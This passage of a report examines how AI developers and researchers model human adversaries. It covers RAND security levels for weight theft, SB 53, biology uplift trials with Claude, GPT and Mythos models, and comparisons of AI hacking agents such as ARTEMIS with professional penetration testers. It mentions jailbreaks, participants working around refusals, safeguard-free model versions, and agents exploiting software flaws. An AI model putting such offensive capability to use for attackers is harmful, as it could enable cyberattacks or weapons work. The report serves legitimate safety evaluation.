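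By 1 September OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. *Path to Astra* (2026) cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have learned about some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

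OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise it but not give it ideas. According to the system card, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

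This is strong evidence that Astra could attack well-defended software by itself, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra did not successfully attack a fully hardened target in Irregular's tests. A stricter reading of the threshold could have left Astra at High. OpenAI's reading is more sensible for a safety rule, because a company that waited for a long list of broken systems would apply its strongest safeguards too late. OpenAI still released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first announcement, after judging the new safeguards sufficient.

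### The team that steals the model

The frameworks also consider human teams that might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a dangerous model needs protection from theft. RAND designed its scale of attackers to help developers plan that protection, and paired each category with a security level of the same number. A company at Security Level 3 (SL3) should be able to keep out the ten experienced hackers of OC3. SL4 is meant to keep out the 100 people of OC4, and SL5 the largest state operations.

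The pairing lets a policy refer to a detailed adversary with a short label. For models that could help a well-resourced team make a new weapon, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level paired with a 100-person team. But Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following such industry-wide recommendations alone. In its own plan for these models, it promises protections at least as strong as the ones it already uses for the lower threshold, but does not promise to be able to stop a 100-person team.

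In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders under pressure from a state, from the threats covered by the security standard it then applied to its most capable models. It argued that the biological threat at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards) than through theft. A threat model can properly exclude some attackers, but this argument has a gap, because a single thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

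RAND's numbers look more exact than its method allows. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. Its estimates of which attackers could use which methods are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND also described its categories as points along a continuum rather than distinct groups. The scale is a reasonable common language, but SL4 is not a measured guarantee against exactly 100 people.

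In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better. They listed 44 ways to steal these insights and proposed five more security levels, matched to the same five attackers. Weights are enormous files, which makes copying them easier to notice. An insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so the same attackers can steal it much more easily. To protect insights from the strongest attackers, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on its researchers' travel and remote work. Under the scheme, each company decides which of its secrets are worth protecting this heavily.

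### The human in California's law

The catastrophic risks covered by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the law, "expert-level" describes the quality of the help, which anyone could receive, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns help given to an expert. A model that gives a student professor-level advice on such a weapon could therefore fall under the law without reaching the Critical threshold.

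OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI, reflects this difference. It sets out three tiers each for weapons, hacking and loss of control. The middle tier for weapons concerns novices, and one of its examples is information similar to what a person would get by talking to experts. The middle tier for hacking has nearly the same wording as the High threshold but adds a human user, because it concerns models that give a substantial boost to "small organizations".

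SB 53 also covers a model that acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law does not specify this human's skill or budget. The comparison lets the law describe a harmful act without settling whether an AI can intend anything or be guilty of a crime. It also covers harm that no user asked for, unlike thresholds about novices and experts.

The legal threshold for harm is much lower than OpenAI's own. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework is still the basis for how it handles the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise uses its own broad definition of catastrophe and deals with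 the legal one in separate documents. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous only because one applies the law and the other applies the company's policy.

### Are the descriptions too vague to test?

A tester applying Anthropic's old phrase "moderately resourced state programs" would not have known whether to assume a budget of $5 million or $500 million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, similarly called the High threshold for hacking "pretty vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. It also pointed out that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. This is a serious objection to a rule that doesn't mention a human user, because such a rule could miss a large uplift.

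Anthropic replies that exact tests go out of date. In 2024 it stopped fixing its tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It now expects a developer to make a strong argument that its models are safe. Anthropic admits that this has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

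OpenAI responds to the problem with caution. According to the governance framework, it weighs all the evidence together and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. In August 2026, this caution led the company to act on Astra before it had firm proof. But the approach depends on the judgement of a company that also wants to sell the model, and outsiders have no fixed standard for challenging a decision that a model is not over the threshold.

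These replies justify leaving the tests open, but not leaving the team undefined. A developer could state the team's size, budget and available time once, as RAND did for thieves, and still change the tests every month. The description matters even more since 2024, when Anthropic dropped a fixed rule on how much computing power testers should spend bringing out a model's abilities and told them to match the effort they would expect from adversaries. Testers cannot do that if nobody has specified the effort. Anthropic's footnote on the well-resourced team helps by giving a rough budget and level of training, but it omits the team's size and available time. OpenAI gives its novice a basic technical background but doesn't say whether the novice has a weekend or two years.

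## Does AI help people do what a biology team can do?

A company's policy can be vague about who counts as a novice, but researchers who run an uplift trial have to recruit real people and give them a task, tools and a deadline. They have run such trials in biology with beginners, students and scientists with doctorates. The newest AI models clearly help people write better plans, but the largest trial in a working laboratory, which used models from mid-2025, did not show that AI helped novices complete the task.

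### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the user in their threat model, such as undergraduates if that user is a novice. They randomly assign participants to groups and give everyone the same task and time limit. Participants can usually use the internet, and one group can also use an AI model. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them.

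Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a study that gives participants the ordinary product tests the model and its safeguards together. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, researchers have to give participants a version that doesn't refuse.

A study's result depends most on whether participants write a plan or do laboratory work. A written task takes hours or days, and it can cover a dangerous subject because nobody makes anything. But a person may write a good plan and be unable to carry it out, and graders may reward an answer for its length. Laboratory work gives a more direct result, since the cells are either alive or dead at the end. But it takes weeks, costs far more, and has to substitute harmless materials for dangerous ones.

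### Two early trials of written plans

The first two well-known trials appeared in January 2024 and tested models that newer ones have since far surpassed. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two AI chatbots from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack.

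Four specialists in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1 to 9. The biologists judged whether the science would work, and the security specialists judged whether the operation would. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), which penalises a plan that scores well on one and very low on the other. One team with a chatbot scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, so its overall score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

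Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and no plan was good enough for an attacker to use. Of three extra teams, two whose members had little experience of biology or AI scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a chatbot. The third, which was skilled at jailbreaking, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, but its plan skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues found that this team's biology score came from careful reading of the scientific literature and owed very little to the chatbot. Who was on a team seemed to matter much more than whether the team had AI. With only four internet-only teams, those differences between people could have hidden a real effect of the chatbots.

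OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of individuals. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had up to five hours for five research tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release.

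Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, though they noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only that. The completeness scores are harder to trust, because AI models write at length and people using the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

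Experts appeared to gain more than students, but the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' larger gain may have come from their knowledge or from their unrestricted model, and the trial cannot separate the two. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the RAND and OpenAI studies had limitations too serious for either to be treated as conclusive.

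### Novices in a real laboratory

Neither trial involved laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with it. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

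The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and every leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of on those participants' devices. Everyone had taken four hours of training in how to use AI. The researchers then told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

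Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among the 128 people who attended almost every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, even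 though few of them finished.

The models' clearest failure was in helping people assemble DNA. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the trial, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

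### What a result that is not significant leaves open

AI can make a real difference even when a study finds "no significant difference." Researchers use a significance test to judge whether chance alone could easily have produced the gap between two groups. When very few people succeed, chance can produce large gaps, so the test will miss a real effect unless it is very large. Only nine people in this trial completed the three central tasks. If one more person with AI had finished, the two groups would have had nearly the same success rate.

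Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as those without it, but this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' chances by about three quarters or multiplied them by 2.6. Given a 6.6% success rate without AI, the upper figure would mean that about 17% of novices succeed with it.

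The trial had so little statistical power because the tasks were harder than the researchers had planned for. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Using the success rates they observed, they calculated that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, only about 36% of the time. It would detect a tripling of the odds 73% of the time.

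Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This estimate calls for some caution because they chose the analysis after the trial, but it draws on far more evidence than nine successes. The models probably helped these novices a little and almost certainly did not triple their chance of success.

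A safety team should care about the upper end of such an interval as much as the middle. OpenAI made a similar point in 2024, observing that many standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. The upper limit in this trial applies only to average novices who used mid-2025 models for eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

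### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run uplift trials on written plans for several generations of its Claude models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people in the company's 2025 trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) drew on this trial and several other tests. The company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help to people with basic technical training, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

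By April 2026 Anthropic was testing people with much more training. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. The marking scheme included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself.

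| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 failures as its threshold for a notable result. No group's average came close to that, although the best single protocol had two failures. The results for the older models are a reason to be cautious about small groups, because users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5, who had worked under slightly different conditions.

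The five protocols that the model wrote alone matched or beat at least half of those that biologists wrote with its help. So a biologist with a doctorate added little or nothing to the model's work on this task. But someone would still have to carry out even a perfect protocol, and Anthropic stresses that this procedure is difficult for experts too.

Two further exercises tested whether the model could help with something new. In one, ten biologists used it to draft plans for a catastrophic biological agent, and outside experts judged that none of the plans both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. The model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. In the other exercise, more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading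 expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

Anthropic called its conclusion about the next model, Mythos 5, "much less clear" than those about earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace rare expert talent. It reached the same view of Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

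These decisions depend heavily on a few people's opinions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, found that most of the case for keeping Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold came from exercises in which people judged the model's strategic sense, ideas and technical advice to be poor. Expert opinion is a reasonable way to assess these qualities, but another panel might have applied a different standard.

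In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it had vetted and released the same model to the public, with stronger biology safeguards, as Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to write research reports with the model's help. One scenario was about viruses that infect bacteria and the other was about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model.

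Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at finding literature and analysing data, but it overrated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. The 15-day figure is also a grader's guess about what would have happened without AI, which a trial with a comparison group would have measured. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 belonged below the higher threshold but doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

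### Experts as the yardstick

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so developers also compare models' exam scores with those of human experts. The best-known exam in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions that virologists wrote and reviewed, including 172 that require interpreting an image. Experts got 21.1% of the text-only questions right.

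Anthropic uses a slightly different expert average, 22.1%, for the questions with images. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on those questions and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, more than two and a half times the expert average. The test measures one kind of knowledge well, and the models passed human virologists on it some time ago.

The test is much less useful for predicting what a novice can do with a model. Hong and colleagues chose the models in their laboratory trial partly for their high scores on it, yet those models made no clear difference to how many novices finished. The researchers suggest that experts write the test questions in precise technical language that already contains most of the diagnosis. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which details to report, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. Participants also underused the models. For instance, 40% of those with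 AI never uploaded a picture.

In its 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

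Most of the experts expected AI to reach those levels between 2030 and 2040. But the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test by April 2025.

The survey doesn't quite support the conclusion that the annual risk is now 1.5%. The experts gave that figure for several abilities together, and matching the virologists was only one of them. They also seem to have expected this exam to be very hard for AI. If it turned out to be much easier than they believed, passing it may be weaker evidence of danger than they assumed.

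The same institute later asked forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial. According to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, expected 8% and 16%. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group succeeded. Experts had underestimated how well AI would do on the exam, and then overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory, with or without AI. The fivefold estimate is therefore best read as a measure of how worried informed people were in 2025.

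### Can AI pass on practical skill?

Much of the disagreement about these results concerns tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that written information is only a small part of what such a programme needs. Scientists learn the rest by working beside people who already have the skill, and they keep it only if their organisation is stable and lets them share what they know. In her account, a Soviet plant that received another institute's written procedures still needed several years and the help of that institute's scientists to make them work. On this view, an AI trained on every published paper would still lack this unwritten knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons fits her argument well.

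The biologist Roger Brent and the RAND researcher Greg McKelvey replied in 2025 that safety assessments had relied too heavily on the idea of tacit skill. They argued that people can put much of this supposedly tacit skill into words, and that an AI can then explain it step by step and answer questions. They pointed to people without formal training who had taught themselves dangerous technical work, including the Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives before his 2011 attacks. They also tested models from 2024 and judged that the models could already guide a user accurately through a complex virology task.

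The laboratory trial gives some support to both sides. Experts had thought that growing human cells would be hard to learn without a teacher, because it takes clean technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. More than half of the internet group managed it with no teacher and no AI, which supports Brent and McKelvey's view that people can learn much practical skill from public sources. But the popularity of YouTube suggests that people learn this kind of skill better by watching than by reading, which would make a chatbot that answers in text a poor teacher.

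The models failed worst at choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, an analytical task that depends heavily on written knowledge. Developers can fix errors in analysing sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of them. A repeat of the trial with the models of late 2026 could therefore come out quite differently, whereas better models might change little if lack of hands-on skill had been the main obstacle.

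The trial provides less evidence on the other half of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, which concerns organisations. Its participants worked alone in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real group would need to find money, equipment and materials, keep its members working together, and avoid the police. Brent and McKelvey's case is stronger for single procedures than for running such a project.

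Critics of AI exams often argue that the real obstacle is materials and equipment rather than knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of exam questions about dangerous knowledge, replies that this obstacle may shrink as laboratories automate their work and more companies do experiments for hire. It adds that some kinds of knowledge help people get hold of materials. Both replies are plausible, but they concern what may happen, whereas materials are hard to obtain today. OpenAI concluded from its own trial that dangerous information was already easier to find online than it had realised. Since biological attacks have still been rare, it thought that access to laboratories and expertise was the more likely bottleneck.

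### Novice, expert or team?

A threat model could treat a novice with AI as a novice, an expert or a whole team. The laboratory trial supports treating them as a novice, at least for mid-2025 models, because people with AI completed the work about as rarely as people without it. In RAND's study, the teams with little biology experience also wrote some of the worst plans, even though they had a chatbot.

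For planning, the case for treating a novice with AI as an expert is now quite strong. Even in OpenAI's early trial, on two of the five stages, students with GPT-4 matched experts who had only the internet. Working alone, Mythos Preview wrote protocols as good as those biologists wrote with its help, so a novice who handed it the whole job might have got a similar document. But the novice would be less able to spot its mistakes. Anthropic's specialists found the model most helpful in subjects they knew least about, and one warned that this could be because they couldn't see its errors there.

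The comparison with a team is the weakest of the three. Members of a good team divide the work and tell each other when an idea is bad. Mythos Preview tended to elaborate on bad ideas, and seven months later Mythos 5.2 still had trouble identifying which details mattered. Even with that model, the best report in the virus scenario exercise came from a team of subject specialists, which suggests that AI had not made human expertise redundant.

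Zhang's separate attributes describe this unevenness better than a single label does. AI raises a novice's knowledge close to an expert's but doesn't change the person's manual skill, money, equipment or number of colleagues. The right model of the adversary therefore depends on what was holding them back. An expert's plan changes little for a lone beginner who lacks a laboratory and the skill to use one, so the analyst should still assume something near a novice, with an allowance for the upper end of the trial's interval. A well-funded group that has a laboratory and competent technicians, and lacks only a specialist to direct them, has much more to gain. AI fills that role, and an analyst would be wise to treat the group as a complete team for any work the scientific literature already covers.

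## How do AI agents compare with expert human hackers?

Human teams are a more natural yardstick for AI in hacking than in biology, because an AI agent can carry out a computer attack by itself, while a biological plan still needs someone to carry it out in a laboratory. An agent is a model that takes many actions in sequence, using software tools, with little human direction. Researchers can give an agent and a professional hacker the same target and compare what they find. In late 2025, the best agent in one such comparison did about as well as a strong professional working for ten hours. By mid-2026, some of the tests on which researchers had timed people had become too easy for the leading models, but nobody was defending the targets in those tests.

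### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) provides the most realistic comparison. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, hired ten penetration testers, who are paid to break into organisations' systems and report the flaws. The testers and several AI agents attacked a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. Each tester started with an ordinary student's account and worked for about ten hours. For ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, only what it found in its first ten hours counted.

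In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model keeps a task list and starts sub-agents to carry out the tasks, up to eight at once in this study. A separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises the work so far and starts a new session, so it can run for many hours. The researchers tested one version that used GPT-5 throughout and another that combined several models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

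Each valid flaw earned one to eight points for its seriousness, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. Anyone who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got no points for exploitation and also lost a fifth of what exploiting it would have earned.

| Competitor | Flaws reported | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human tester | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
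| Second-best human tester | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring human tester | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, an older agent, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The scoring formula is debatable, but this version would also have come second on seriousness alone, and third on either difficulty alone or the number of valid flaws.

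The second place and the $18-an-hour cost in the study's summary belong to different versions of the agent. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and came seventh.

Both versions of ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the human testers did. Eight of the ten testers submitted no invalid findings, while ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page. False alarms matter less to a criminal than to a company that pays people to check every report. The criminal's agent can try each reported flaw and move on if it fails, although a failed attempt could still cause trouble if it alerts someone.

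ARTEMIS also worked only with text commands, which both hurt and helped it. Eight of the ten testers took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page in their browser. ARTEMIS found the same product and reported some minor faults in it, but missed the serious one. However, the testers gave up on an old server because its encryption was outdated and their browsers wouldn't open it. Both versions of ARTEMIS set their software to ignore the encryption problem and got in. This is a small, real example of the weakness in the bounding argument's third premise, because an agent that was worse overall than the best tester found a way in that all ten had missed.

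The software around a model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professional testers when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex, and none when it ran inside CyAgent. Codex stopped work in under 20 minutes. Two other agents refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals. An analyst who had tested GPT-5 only with CyAgent would have concluded that it was worse than all ten testers. A standard set of hacking exercises would not have revealed the mistake, because GPT-5 scored about the same on it with ARTEMIS (48.6%) as with CyAgent (45.9%).

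The conditions were easier than in a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Participants also had less time than in most professional tests, which last one or two weeks, and there were too few of them for meaningful statistical tests. The models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents could do a year later.

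### Contests with and without AI

In a capture-the-flag contest, competitors break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text called flags. Hack The Box, a security training company, runs many of these contests and has let AI agents enter. In an April 2025 contest, five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, but the best of them finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams, according to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*.

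Hack The Box held a much larger contest, NeuroGrid, in November 2025. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. The teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. People directed the agents, so the contest compared people who had AI with people who did not, like an uplift trial. But the teams were not randomly assigned, so those with agents may have been stronger to begin with.

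The company calculated that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. That figure includes more than 500 human teams that tried at least one challenge and solved none. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges, compared with 16% for those without it, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio was also about 1.7 among the top 5% of teams.

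The top teams with AI were about four times as fast as the top human teams. Reports conflict on speed in the rest of the field. Hack The Box reports that the average team with AI was 43% faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes such teams as marginally slower.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. There were three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. This is good evidence that in late 2025 some people could still do things that AI-assisted teams could not. It is weaker evidence that the best humans were better in general, because there were eight times as many human teams, which made it more likely that one of them would be exceptional.

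At the company's next yearly benchmark, in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams brought an AI agent, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solution came 13.8 hours into the event, compared with 26.1 hours two years earlier. AI may not explain all of the improvement, because the agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags and the number and mix of challenges had also changed. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* calls the timings "directional performance signals".

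Hack The Box has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should train their staff to work with AI, so its counts of who solved what deserve more trust than its advice. The 2026 contest also complicates any purely human benchmark. The best hackers increasingly work with agents, so a team that agrees to work without them may no longer represent the best that people can do.

For the UK government, RAND tested whether AI chatbots helped people below expert level to hack. Participants had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder challenges, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) reported no statistically significant uplift. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent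 that can run commands itself, using Anthropic's 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the two studies can't show which change mattered more. One model also saved time by using progress that another had left on a target. Even so, the uplift trial was out of date within a year, because it had measured how well novices could follow a chatbot's advice, and by April 2026 a novice could hand the whole job to a model.

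### Measuring difficulty in human hours

Contest results show who won, but they don't show how hard a task an AI can manage. The time-horizon method, which the research organisation METR introduced for software work, measures difficulty by how long the task takes a human expert. It has four steps:

1. Researchers collect tasks of very different lengths and time experts on each one.
2. They have the AI attempt every task, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds.
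3. They fit a curve to the results, which shows how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve passes through a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

The usual curve is a logistic function. If an expert needs time *t* for a task, the AI's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and p is one half. The number *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1. The AI has a 73% chance of completing a 30-minute task, 27% for a two-hour task and 12% for a four-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only for tasks of about 23 minutes or less, so its time horizon is an hour at 50% reliability but about 23 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon may matter more for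 an attacker who can retry without being noticed, while the 80% horizon should matter more for one who would be caught after a single mistake.

A one-hour horizon means that the task would take a person an hour. The AI may finish it in five minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has applied the method to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to reading and writing 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, did much better than either trend predicted.

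Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar pace. It tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten professionals and estimated that the length of task models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts about three hours.

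The doubling times are easier to trust than the horizons. If every human time in a study were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time becomes inaccurate when the errors differ between short and long tasks, and AISI's data has this weakness. The institute timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for those.

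The newest models also exceed what these tasks can measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the long tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI estimates a model's horizon from the task length at which it starts to fail. It kept its tight token limit partly because, without it, the models failed too rarely for it to calculate a horizon. Its figures for these models are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what they can do.

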